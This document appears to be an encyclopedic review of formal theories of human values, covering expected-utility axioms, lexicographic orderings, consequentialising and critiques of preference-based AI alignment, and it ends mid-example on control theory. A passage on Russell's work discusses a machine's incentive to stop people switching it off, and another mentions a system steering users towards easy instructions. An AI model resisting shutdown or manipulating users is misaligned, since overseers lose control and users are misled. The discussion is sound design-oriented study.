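# Formal and Semiformal Theories of Human Values

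## What makes a theory of human values formal

Formal and semiformal theories of human values are attempts to define what a value is precisely enough to reason or compute with. Philosophers, economists, control engineers and computer scientists have produced them. A value here is anything a person or group cares about and tries to bring about or live by, such as honesty, comfort or the welfare of one's children. A value system is all of a person's or group's values, together with how they weigh, order or relate them.

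A theory of values is formal if it specifies what mathematical object a value is (such as a ranking, a function, or a hidden variable in a statistical model) and how that object relates to choice or behaviour. A semiformal theory specifies the parts of a value system and how they relate, but leaves some of them without a mathematical definition. Theories that do neither are informal, as is most of what people have written about values.

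### One case, described three ways

Suppose Anna's friend Ben has written a novel and asks what she thinks of it. She finds it dull. She values both honesty and kindness, and here they conflict.

An informal theory might be that Anna cares about telling the truth and about not hurting people, and that a good friend finds words that do both. This is easy to understand and may be good advice, but it fits whatever Anna does next. Whether she praises or criticises the book, we can explain her choice afterwards by saying she gave more weight to kindness or to honesty.

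A semiformal theory would give each value a grounding, which specifies what the value amounts to in a particular domain, and state how the values relate. Honesty might amount to Ben not coming away with a false belief about his book, and kindness to Ben not feeling humiliated. The relation might be that honesty takes priority while Ben can still revise, and kindness takes priority once the book is in print. This theory can be wrong, since Anna would contradict it if she flattered Ben about a draft and then picked apart the printed copy. It still doesn't settle how much humiliation is too much, or what Anna does about a draft that goes to the printer tomorrow.

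A mathematical model closes those gaps by assigning quantities. Let each of Anna's options have a score for honesty, *h*, and a score for kindness, *k*:

| Option | *h* | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Frank verdict | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Tactful criticism | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Praise | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight Anna gives to honesty, and suppose she picks the option with the highest total *U* = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*k*. Tactful criticism scores 0.7 whatever the weight. The frank verdict scores 0.2 + 0.8*w*, so Anna picks it only if *w* is above 0.625. Praise scores 1 − *w*, so she picks it only if *w* is below 0.3. An observer who trusts the model and sees Anna choose tactful criticism can conclude that *w* is between 0.3 and 0.625, and can then predict what she will do when a different friend shows her a painting.

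A theory of values can be formal without using numbers. The rule "compare the options on honesty, and use kindness only to break ties" has no weights, but it orders the options exactly, and Anna always gives the frank verdict if she follows it.

The model also has drawbacks. The scores in the table are invented, and a serious theory would need to explain where such numbers come from. Once *w* has a fixed value that avoids a tie, one option is best, and nothing in the model represents Anna being torn.

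### The basic terms

An outcome is a way that things may turn out, such as Ben rewriting the book or giving up writing. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include a reason. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala (2016) describes preference in economic theory as a black box that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a choice. Economists can model behaviour this way without knowing anyone's motives, but the main objection to preferences as a theory of value is that they leave those motives out.

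A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes they prefer. Anna's *U* is a utility function if each option leads to a single known outcome. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions, and an agent tries to accumulate those numbers over time. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from a numerical signal by trial and error. Researchers in that field also use "value" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. As Sotala explains, a "value function" gives each state the reward that an agent can expect to collect from there onwards. A state that brings no reward itself can still have a high value if rewards reliably follow from it.

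A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "criticise drafts, praise printed books". A norm is a shared rule or expectation that guides behaviour in a group. If everyone in Ben's writing circle gives blunt comments, Anna may feel she should too, whatever her own weights are.

Writers on AI often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, as McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) found in the papers they reviewed for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They suggest treating values as the most general and abstract of the three, goals as what values become in a given context, and preferences as priorities among options, based on both values and goals. This order matters when someone tries to infer values from goals, since the value behind a goal may not be obvious.

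### Three questions a theory can answer

Theories of value differ in the question they address as well as in their precision. Descriptive theories concern what people value, normative theories concern what people should value, and theories of design concern what an AI system should target.

The answers can differ widely in Anna's case. Suppose she almost always praises, so that a weight on honesty below 0.3 describes her well. That doesn't mean she should continue, and she may herself think she is being cowardly. Suppose also that a company builds a program to comment on manuscripts. Its designers could copy the weights that people like Anna reveal through their behaviour, or the weights those people would defend, or they could decide that software should be franker than a friend because no friendship depends on it. A designer who uses observed behaviour as the program's target is taking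 a normative position, usually without arguing for it.

Researchers usually divide AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions, into the normative problem of choosing which values a system should follow and the technical problem of getting it to follow them. McKinlay and colleagues found much less work on the normative problem than on the technical one, and most of it was at a high conceptual level. They also cite the philosopher Margit Sutrop's warning that developers may assume sufficiently capable AI will bring a solution to the normative problem.

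### Where the area came from

The mathematics comes from several fields. In game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to construct a utility function from a person's preferences, if those preferences meet certain consistency conditions. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to work out fair terms between two neighbours. Control engineers were meanwhile designing controllers to minimise a stated cost, and in the 1960s Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse problem of finding which cost a given controller minimises. George Pugh applied ideas about decision systems to human drives in the 1970s. In AI, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed methods in 2000 for inferring a reward function from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning. Between 2011 and 2014 Daniel Dewey and Nate Soares described what became known as the value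 learning problem, which is how to build a system that first learns human values and then acts on them. McKinlay and colleagues found that papers on value alignment began to appear in substantial numbers around 2015.

### Sotala's eight criteria

Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, complained in 2016 that none of the people proposing value learning had yet given a satisfactory definition of a human value. He offered one himself, in which values are concepts that past rewards have charged with feeling. He also wrote down eight criteria for judging it, and they apply equally well to its rivals. Four of them bear on whether a theory is correct:

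1. *Psychologically realistic.* At a minimum, the theory should correctly predict what most typical people do in experiments. A learner that starts from a false picture of people will get their values wrong.
2. *Compatible with individual variation.* Psychologists tend to study typical people and averages, but the theory has to fit everyone, including non-Western and autistic people.
3. *Testable.* The theory should make predictions clear enough to check, because a vague model is of no use to a designer.
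4. *Integrated with existing theories.* It should fit what moral psychology, neuroscience, behavioural economics and neighbouring fields already know. A clash suggests that something important is missing.

The other four bear on whether the theory would help anyone to build a value learner:

5. *Suited for exhaustively modelling different values.* This includes abstract and idiosyncratic ones, such as one person's particular idea of living free from outside manipulation.
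6. *Suited for modelling internal conflicts and higher-order desires.* An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. The theory should represent the conflict and the way people resolve it.
7. *Suited for modelling changing and evolving values.* An AI system could then warn people about choices that they will predictably regret, and would not enforce an old set of values after people had moved on.
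8. *Suited for generalising from existing values to new ones.* American law once gave a landowner everything above the land to an indefinite height. Then came aircraft, and Congress and the Supreme Court had to work out what ownership of land had been for. A theory of values should help with cases like that.

Sotala added the criteria after a reviewer pointed out that his paper contained no evaluation, so they are one author's checklist rather than an agreed standard. Applying them to his own theory, he wrote that it was not yet specific enough to make new predictions and did not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. It would also have failed to predict a known result, that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. He then evaluated a proposal by Can Eren Sezener, who identifies a person's values with a reward function that can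 be any computer program. This definition is broad enough to fit almost any individual and any value that a computer can represent, but for the same reason it makes no specific predictions. It also offers no obvious way to extend values to new situations, and its single running total of reward seems unable to represent inner conflict.

Breadth and testability are in tension here, and Anna's weighted sum favors testability where Sezener's proposal favors breadth. The weighted sum makes precise predictions, and different weights can represent different people. But it covers only two values, needs new scores for every new option, and has no way to represent conflict. The eight criteria test a theory as a description and as a design tool, but they don't test whether the values it describes are worth having.

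### Turchin's two axes, and a dispute about formalisation

Criteria are useful for grading theories, but classifying them requires a separate scheme. In *Literature Review*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger reviewed the theories that 22 AI safety writers had proposed up to the beginning of 2019 and arranged them on two axes.

One axis is complexity, meaning how much it would take to write down the values, not the theory. In the simplest theories, people have only two drives, survival and reproduction, or a single desire for pleasure. In the most complex, a person's values are a vast table linking every concept the person has to some amount of reward. The other axis runs from internal to behavioural. Internalists hold that values exist inside the brain, whether or not anyone finds a way to read them, while behaviourists hold that values appear only in conduct, such as choosing or approving.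 A behavioural theory therefore tends to merge the definition of a value with the method for extracting it. For example, if a value is defined as what a person would approve of, asking for the person's approval is also the way to find it. Turchin and Denkenberger also separate theories that would apply to any possible mind from those that depend on facts about human brains, and they warn that the general ones may still contain hidden assumptions, such as that a mind is stable and unified.

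Their paper opens with the claim that most safety researchers think the idea of human values is underdefined and needs further formalisation. A reader of a shorter version online objected that most of the people on the list had never called for formalisation, which is a much stronger demand than wanting to understand human values better. The longer version keeps the claim and adds a footnote on who counts as a safety researcher, which does not answer the reader's objection.

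Several researchers on the list doubted that human values could be defined, or looked for ways to avoid defining them directly. Eric Drexler thought it seemed impossible to define them in a way that would be generally accepted. Roman Yampolskiy called them inconsistent and changeable, and concluded that nobody could program them into a machine. Nick Bostrom suggested methods that need no direct definition, and Paul Christiano worked with human approval, which is easier to measure. Vanessa Kosoy takes the opposing view most clearly. She conjectures that there is a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality in which human values are well defined. She compares them to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can work with even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Her conjectured theory has yet to be developed, and the sceptics doubt that values resemble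 the sun in this respect.

### What alignment researchers do in practice

Most work on aligning AI systems contains no stated theory of values, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026). They began with four heavily cited papers, three on language-model assistants and one on training agents from human preferences. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, ranked them by citations, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the five annotators read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

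| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Describes values "thinly", apart from any social setting | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

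Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It drops when nearly every paper gets the same answer, so a modest kappa alongside high raw agreement is not a concern. The findings on preferences and utility look reasonably reliable. The figure for the share of papers that leave values undefined is less reliable, and the last two rows can't support strong conclusions because the annotators disagreed about half the time. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but their fifteen per-question figures average about 70%.

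The sample also matters. A paper that cites those four is likely to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a system's outputs, researchers train a reward model to predict their verdicts, and the system learns to score highly on that model. Maximisation is therefore part of the method, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the 87% is no surprise. Their sample covers one influential tradition, up to 2024, and they write as critics of it.

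A team that leaves human values undefined can still have a theory of them. If it fits a reward model to people's choices and then maximises the model's output, it has adopted a formal theory in which a value is whatever the fitted function rewards. But it has given no argument that this function matches human values, or even comes close.

McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus for papers up to November 2023, added others from bibliographies, and ended with 172. One coder read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all of them and the full text of 85. Most of these papers took their idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that people everywhere share a small set of basic values but rank them differently. The reviewers attribute the theory's popularity to its good empirical support and a structure that suits machines.

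One review finds that the field relies mainly on preferences, while the other finds that it relies mainly on Schwartz's theory of values. Much of this difference comes from how the reviews selected papers. McKinlay and colleagues kept only papers that tried to define value alignment, which excluded many of the papers in the other review that do not define values. They also started from a keyword search instead of the literature on training assistants. Because of these differences, their figures cannot confirm or refute the 79%. Both reviews find that authors use "values" and "preferences" interchangeably.

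### Does formalising a value distort it?

One objection to requiring explicit definitions is that defining a value may do more harm than leaving it undefined. *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (Fish and Stark, 2021) collects the arguments for this objection, most of them from disputes about fairness in machine learning.

The most familiar objection to formal theories concerns proxies. Nobody can measure kindness directly, so a modeller measures something related to it. Suppose that Anna's kindness score depends on how broadly Ben smiles in the minute after she speaks. Flattery then scores highest, and a system built to maximise the score will flatter. A related objection is that a model leaves out whatever it has no variable for. Over the years Ben may learn that Anna's praise means nothing, but if the model has no variable for trust, that loss does not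 count. Critics of fairness measures say the same about social standing. A statistical test can confirm that two groups receive loans at equal rates while members of one group are still treated as inferiors. A third objection is that several exact definitions of fairness conflict, and mathematics alone cannot determine which to use, so the modeller chooses, often without telling anyone.

Fish and Stark accept most of this and still defend formal models within limits. A model can expose a disagreement that vague language hides, because two people who both praise "fairness" may find that they want different formulas. Their basic test has two parts. The model must bear a reasonable relation to the value it represents, and people must use it for a purpose that supports that same value. They add four conditions for the modeller:

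- *Value fidelity*: develop the model for a particular setting, keep it there, and check throughout whether its workings match the value as people practise it.
- *Accuracy*: scrutinise the data, the proxies and the assumptions behind each variable, and not just the quality of the predictions.
- *Value legibility*: bring morally important effects into the model, or deal with them openly by some other means.
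- *Value contestation*: treat the choice of definition as a dispute in which the modeller is one party, and give those affected a say.

The first question is whether to build the model at all. They concede that this is awkward to answer, because modellers should not build a model without knowing its consequences, which they often can't learn until they build it.

These conditions describe how to conduct a project but do not specify how close a relation must be to count as reasonable, so two careful teams could apply them and disagree. They are also meant mainly for models that make or guide decisions about people. A psychologist who uses Anna's weighted sum to predict her behaviour, and discards it when it fails, is much less likely to cause the harms that concern the critics.

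Value fidelity poses a harder problem for a general theory of human values, because it requires modellers to use each model only in the setting for which it was made. Two of Sotala's criteria, exhaustive coverage and generalisation to new circumstances, require a theory to apply across settings. Someone who accepts both value fidelity and these criteria could still have a general theory of how people come to value things, but would have to work out what counts as honesty or kindness in each new setting.

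## Values as a ranking of outcomes

Decision theorists derive their numbers from a person's preferences, whereas the scores in Anna's weighted sum were invented. They ask how the person ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes. If the answers meet a few conditions, they can calculate a utility for every outcome. On this view, the ranking is the person's value system, and the utilities are a compact way of writing it down.

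### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out the conditions in 1944. Their theory covers lotteries, which are options that lead to outcomes with known probabilities. Write *A* ≼ *B* if a person finds *B* at least as desirable as *A*. If *B* ≼ *A* is also true, the person is indifferent (*A* ~ *B*). If it is false, the person strictly prefers *B* (*A* ≺ *B*). The expression {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*B*} stands for a lottery that yields *A* with probability *p* and otherwise *B*. The four axioms, as they appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), are:

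- *Completeness.* For any *A* and *B*, either *A* ≼ *B* or *B* ≼ *A*. The person can compare every pair of options.
- *Transitivity.* If *A* ≼ *B* and *B* ≼ *C*, then *A* ≼ *C*. The ranking has no loops.
- *Continuity.* If *A* ≼ *B* ≼ *C*, then there is some *p* for which {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*C*} ~ *B*. Some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle.
- *Independence.* If *A* ≼ *B*, then {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*C*} ≼ {*pB*, (1 − *p*)*C*} for any *C* and any *p*. Mixing the same third prospect into two options does not reverse their order.

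The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*O*₂) + …

Here *p*₁ is the lottery's probability of outcome *O*₁, and so on. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. If *u* works, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does.

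The same idea lets us measure utilities. Suppose Anna can praise Ben's dull draft of a novel, in which case he will certainly publish it, or be frank, in which case he will either rewrite it well or give up writing. She ranks the good rewrite best, publishing the dull draft second, and giving up worst. We set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then ask Anna what chance of a good rewrite would make frankness exactly as attractive as praise. If she answers 3/4, the utility of publishing the dull draft is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5 it would be 4, and her preferences would be the same. We can also use this utility to predict that Anna will be frank if she thinks frankness has an 80% chance of producing a good rewrite, and will praise the draft if she thinks the chance is 70%. We could not predict this from the order of the outcomes alone, since another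 person with the same order might put the dull draft at 0.5 and be frank in both cases.

The theorem shows that consistent preferences can be represented numerically, but not that anyone calculates utilities or even has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a further claim, the "Reality Condition", that a person whom we can represent as maximising expected utility really does prefer acts with higher expected utility. Several philosophers reject this claim because we can also represent the same person as having different beliefs and failing to maximise expected utility. The theorem also doesn't show that the preferences are good, since even a sadist's preferences can be consistent. Each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so Anna's 0.75 and Ben's 0.75 can't be meaningfully compared.

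The theory therefore depends on its axioms. Decision theorists usually defend them as requirements of rationality, but in a theory of values each axiom is also a claim about what a person's values are like.

### Completeness and parity

If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because Anna will do one thing or another. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and on that view completeness is an assumption that could be false. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose Anna faces this choice and, after long thought, prefers neither option, perhaps because she finds them equally good.

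Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to rule that out. Anna would prefer emigrating with a €1,000 signing bonus to emigrating without one. If emigrating without the bonus were exactly as good as staying, she would therefore prefer emigrating with it to staying. But the bonus leaves her as torn as before. So neither of the original options was better, and they were not equally good either.

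One conclusion is that the options are incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues instead that staying and emigrating are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation parity. We can imagine a job abroad so bad that staying is clearly better, then improve it by €1,000 at a time until it becomes the job Anna has been offered. Chang argues that it would be strange if one such step made two comparable options incomparable. Critics reply that small steps can add up to a change in kind, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. John Broome defends another explanation, that one of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) may hold but "better" is too vague to settle which.

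A set of utility functions can reproduce Anna's pattern, though no single function can on any of these readings. Let *f* be the weight she gives to political freedom. Staying scores *f*, and emigrating scores 1 − *f*, plus 0.01 with the bonus. Suppose *f* has no exact value and every number from 0.4 to 0.6 represents her values equally well. Emigrating with the bonus then scores higher than emigrating without it at every weight, while staying scores higher than both at 0.6 and lower than both at 0.4. Under a cautious rule, Anna would reject an option only if some alternative scores at least as high on every function in the set and higher on at least one. She would then reject emigrating without the bonus whenever the bonus is on offer, and could choose either of the other two options.

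The main argument for completeness is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by her own standards. Suppose Anna has the job with the bonus. Someone offers to swap it for staying, and since she has no preference between the two, she accepts. Then someone offers her the job without the bonus, and she accepts that too. She now has the job she started with, but without the €1,000 bonus. Johan Gustafsson gives the most extensive version of this argument and uses completeness to argue for the other axioms.

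Elliott Thornley's reply, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt, is that Anna can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the job with the bonus, she refuses the job without it. Sami Petersen has turned this into a formal choice rule and shown that it makes people with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps. The rule makes Anna's choices depend on her history. If she had never had the bonus, she might have taken the job without it. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that only the options still ahead of her should matter, which rules this out. But people often let the past matter when they keep promises or stick to plans, so the principle needs more defence than the fear of losing €1,000. Still, a person with incomplete preferences has to remember what she turned down and follow a rule about it, which someone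 with complete preferences doesn't need to do.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this as evidence that some people have incomplete preferences, although inconsistent choices could also come from carelessness or changes of mind.

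### Transitivity and independence

Money pumps are more persuasive against loops. If Anna would swap *A* for *B*, *B* for *C*, and then pay to swap *C* for *A*, a trader can repeat the cycle and collect a fee each time. Even so, some intransitive preferences look reasonable. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000, where each step up brings $10,000 and an increase in electric shock too small to feel. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but at 1,000 he is in agony and would give back all the money to return to 0. Broome argues that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so a person whose judgements form a loop has made a mistake somewhere, even if nobody can say at which step.

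Independence is a premise about risk. It implies that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on what else might have happened. The economist Maurice Allais challenged it in 1953 with a pair of choices like these, in which an organiser draws one of a hundred tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| *L*₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
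| *L*₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| *L*₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer *L*₂ to *L*₁ because *L*₂ is certain, and *L*₃ to *L*₄ because both may pay nothing and *L*₃ has the bigger prize. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. The first requires that 0.34*u*($2,400) be greater than 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), and the second requires that it be smaller.

One response is to redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, so it is a different and worse outcome than getting nothing from *L*₃, and the contradiction disappears. Lara Buchak leaves the outcomes as they were and instead changes the theory, adding a function for how willing a person is to risk something bad for a chance of something good. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she maintains that people who choose in this way are rational and that expected utility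 theory cannot capture their preferences. She is replying to Richard Pettigrew, who thinks it can, and Rachael Briggs, who objects that such people lose a useful way of simplifying decisions. For a theory of values, the dispute is over whether caution is something a person values or a separate part of how she chooses.

### Continuity and duties without a price

Suppose Ben lets Anna read his manuscript after she promises that nobody else will see it. A gossip columnist offers to buy a copy, and she says she would not sell it at any price.

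If she means it, her preferences violate continuity. Let *A* be breaking the promise, *B* keeping it, and *C* keeping it and finding €10 in the street. She ranks them *A* ≺ *B* ≺ *C*. Continuity then requires some probability *p* at which the gamble {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*C*} is exactly as good as *B*, but no such *p* exists. If *p* is above zero, the gamble risks breaking her promise for money, so it is worse than *B*. If *p* is zero, the gamble is just *C*, which is better than *B*.

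A lexicographic ordering fits what Anna says. It ranks options as a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second only if the first letters match. Anna compares her options by how likely she is to keep her promise, and considers money only to break a tie. Her ranking is still complete and transitive, but no single real-valued expected utility function represents it.

A lexicographic ordering is hard to follow in ordinary life, because options rarely tie exactly on the higher-ranked value. If Anna carries the manuscript in her bag on an errand worth €10 to her, there may be a one-in-a-million chance that she leaves it on the bus for a stranger to read. A strict lexicographic ordering would keep her at home. If she goes, a utility theorist will infer that she puts a price on the promise. Assuming that her utility is linear in money, the price is at most about €10 million,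 since a one-in-a-million chance of losing more than that would outweigh €10. In a harsher version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people say they would not risk their lives for $10, yet they will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

Lexicographic theories still have recent defenders. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches use one to formalise the precautionary principle, which puts avoiding catastrophe before ordinary gains. Orri Stefánsson objects that when harm comes in degrees, as in public health, the theory lets trivial differences in harm override everything else, and its defenders have published a reply. Anna could instead answer that her duty is to avoid deliberately betraying Ben, and that losing a bag isn't a betrayal. That is plausible, but it means her ranking has to cover what she does and why, as well as whether a stranger ends up reading the book.

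### Can a ranking express a duty?

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, so their view is easy to state as a ranking of outcomes. Many people don't judge acts only by their consequences. Suppose the columnist already has deals with five other people who have made the same promise to five other authors, and she will drop all five deals if Anna sells. Anna still thinks selling would be wrong, even though it would mean one broken promise instead of five.

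To consequentialise her view is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. The description of each outcome must include who broke the promise. Suppose Anna's utility falls by 10 for every promise she breaks and by 1 for every promise someone else breaks. Refusing then scores −5 and selling scores −10, so she refuses. If she also thinks it wrong to break one promise today to stop herself from breaking five next year, the larger penalty must apply only to promises she breaks now.

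This works, but the ranking is now Anna's alone, whereas the original consequentialist picture gave everyone the same thing to promote, the good. Carl, one of the five, puts the larger penalty on breaking his own promise. He gives −14 to the outcome in which Anna refuses and −1 to the one in which she sells, the reverse of Anna's ranking.

If every moral theory could be rewritten like this, calling a theory consequentialist would tell us nothing about it. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) builds an exact definition of consequentialism from the idea of maximising the good, and shows that several sorts of moral theory don't fit it. One of the definition's three conditions is agent neutrality, which requires the same ranking for everyone, and Anna's view fails it. Another is that there are no moral dilemmas. Suppose Anna had also promised Ben's sister that she would show her anything Ben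 wrote about the family. Some theories hold that Anna now does wrong whatever she chooses. A ranking can't represent that verdict, because when there are only a few options, at least one is always at the top and therefore permissible.

Brown's remaining condition, dominance, in effect requires that the verdicts in different situations could all come from one ordering. If Anna can either decline to help Ben move house or carry one box, many people think both are permissible. But if she could also carry two boxes with no more effort, carrying just one seems wrong, while declining is still allowed. Declining and carrying one box are tied in the first situation, but declining ranks higher in the second, so one ordering cannot produce both sets of verdicts.

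Whether agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints like Anna's depends partly on the definition. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues, against Brown and others, that it can. On this account, moral theories assess states of affairs in the first person. Anna and Carl can then share one ranking that places "I break my promise" very low, where "I" refers to whoever is thinking it.

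A defender of rankings can also add detail to the outcomes, so that "carrying one box when I could have carried two" counts as a separate outcome. Without a limit on such additions, a ranking can be made to fit any behaviour and so rules none out, which was also the problem with Sezener's proposal. Some decision theorists therefore restrict which differences between outcomes a reasonable person may care about. Others accept that utility theory rules out no behaviour and use it only to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires. A designer who wants to predict Anna's behaviour needs the restrictions, which are themselves claims about what is worth caring about.

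### The case against preferences in AI alignment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise many of these difficulties for AI. They call an approach to alignment "preferentist" if it treats human preferences as basic, and they argue that preferences fail as a representation of values, as an account of rationality and as a target for AI systems. They also object to adding up many people's preferences, which raises separate problems of fairness. They acknowledge that the paper covers a lot of ground with short arguments, and they don't claim that any of them is decisive.

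A preference represents a person's values incompletely because it omits the reason behind it. Suppose Anna praises Ben's book to his face, either out of kindness or because she dreads a scene. Her preference is the same in both cases, but if she only dreaded a scene, she may tell him the truth when he asks for comments by post. To predict this, we need to know how she arrived at her preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides, sometimes from an incomplete ranking. They have not worked out how to specify what a concept such as helpfulness involves, which is the hardest part.

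The second criticism concerns the belief that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because any other agent would harm itself by its own standards. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues for this belief but acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. It adds that a powerful machine might still look coherent to humans, because they might be unable to spot its lapses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also stress how much computation coherence takes, and cite a proof that for a large class of utility functions no practical procedure can make choices that obey the axioms. They add that the prediction is not very informative even if it is true, since a system that does nothing also maximises some utility function. The theory also covers only how an agent should pursue its ends, not how it should choose them.

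If preferences need not be complete, designers can deliberately make a system's preferences incomplete. A system with complete preferences may prefer some instructions to others, and could learn to steer its user towards easy ones. Building on Thornley's work, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a system that ranks all outcomes within each task but has no preference between tasks. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

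One problem with preferences as a target is that they change. People acquire a taste for an art by practising it, and they learn to want less when they can't have more. A system that aims to satisfy a person's current preferences might do so by changing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the people whose comparisons train language models usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves, so the training already aims at a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the user's preferences with the standards that suit a system's role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would help Anna understand both options in her choice about emigrating and leave the decision to her.

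### The defenders' replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and probably the best-known defender of preferences as a target for AI, argues against giving machines a fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes a machine whose only aim is to realise human preferences. It begins uncertain about what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, because their wish to do so is evidence about what they want. It also tends to leave alone things whose value it doesn't know.

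This answers the worry about overconfident machines, but being uncertain about a person's ranking is different from the ranking having a gap. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to every weight Anna might place on political freedom from 0.4 to 0.6. If it can learn nothing more, it will act on the average, which gives staying a score of 0.50 and emigrating with the bonus 0.51. It will therefore favour emigration because of the €1,000 bonus, although Anna has no preference. Russell lists malicious and changing preferences among the open problems for his approach.

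Another reply is that the critics have described the outcomes in too little detail. If "Anna praises Ben out of kindness" and "Anna praises Ben out of fear" are separate outcomes, a ranking can distinguish between them. But somebody has to know that motives matter here and that the colour of the envelope doesn't, and the ranking doesn't contain that information. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have developed a more general framework in which preferences depend on the properties a person sees in each option. This lets a modeller state which properties count as legitimate reasons, but the model then contains much more than a ranking.

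Defenders may also replace actual preferences with improved ones. Li contrasts revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, with ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. Using ideal preferences works well for plain mistakes. If Anna praises the draft only because she wrongly believes that criticism would crush Ben, a system can work out what she would want if she knew it wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works less well for someone whose preferences have adapted to poverty or addiction, because she may know all the relevant facts and still want the same things.

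Some philosophers would handle malicious preferences by laundering, which means removing objectionable preferences before counting the rest. If Anna is frank because she enjoys seeing Ben humiliated, more information about his pain may only encourage her. To exclude her preference, a designer needs a standard by which cruelty does not count, and critics object that this standard comes from outside the ranking. A defender can answer that Anna herself would rather not be cruel, so the standard is one of her own preferences. This answer will work for many people, but a designer still needs a rule for which preference has authority when her wish to be kind conflicts with her wish to hurt. The answer is also unavailable for a sadist who approves of his sadism, because he has no preference against being cruel.

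Zhi-Xuan and colleagues face a version of the same question, because somebody has to decide what a good assistant is. They leave that decision to negotiation among the people affected. They also concede that a single scale of reward is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. For these tasks, a ranking can approximate what someone wants well, as long as a person has already decided which considerations to include.

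## Values as the objective of a controller

In optimal control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, a controller steers a system whose state changes over time, with the aim of minimizing a cost that accumulates for as long as the process runs. If we use this theory to describe values, the person is the controller and the cost represents what she wants to avoid. This approach suits values that no single choice can satisfy, such as staying healthy or keeping a friendship going.

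Suppose Anna is paddling a canoe and wants to stay in the middle of the river. Let *x* be her distance from the middle in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. The current carries the canoe outwards at *x* metres per minute, so it drifts faster the further out it is. Anna's paddling adds a sideways speed *u*. The position then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*

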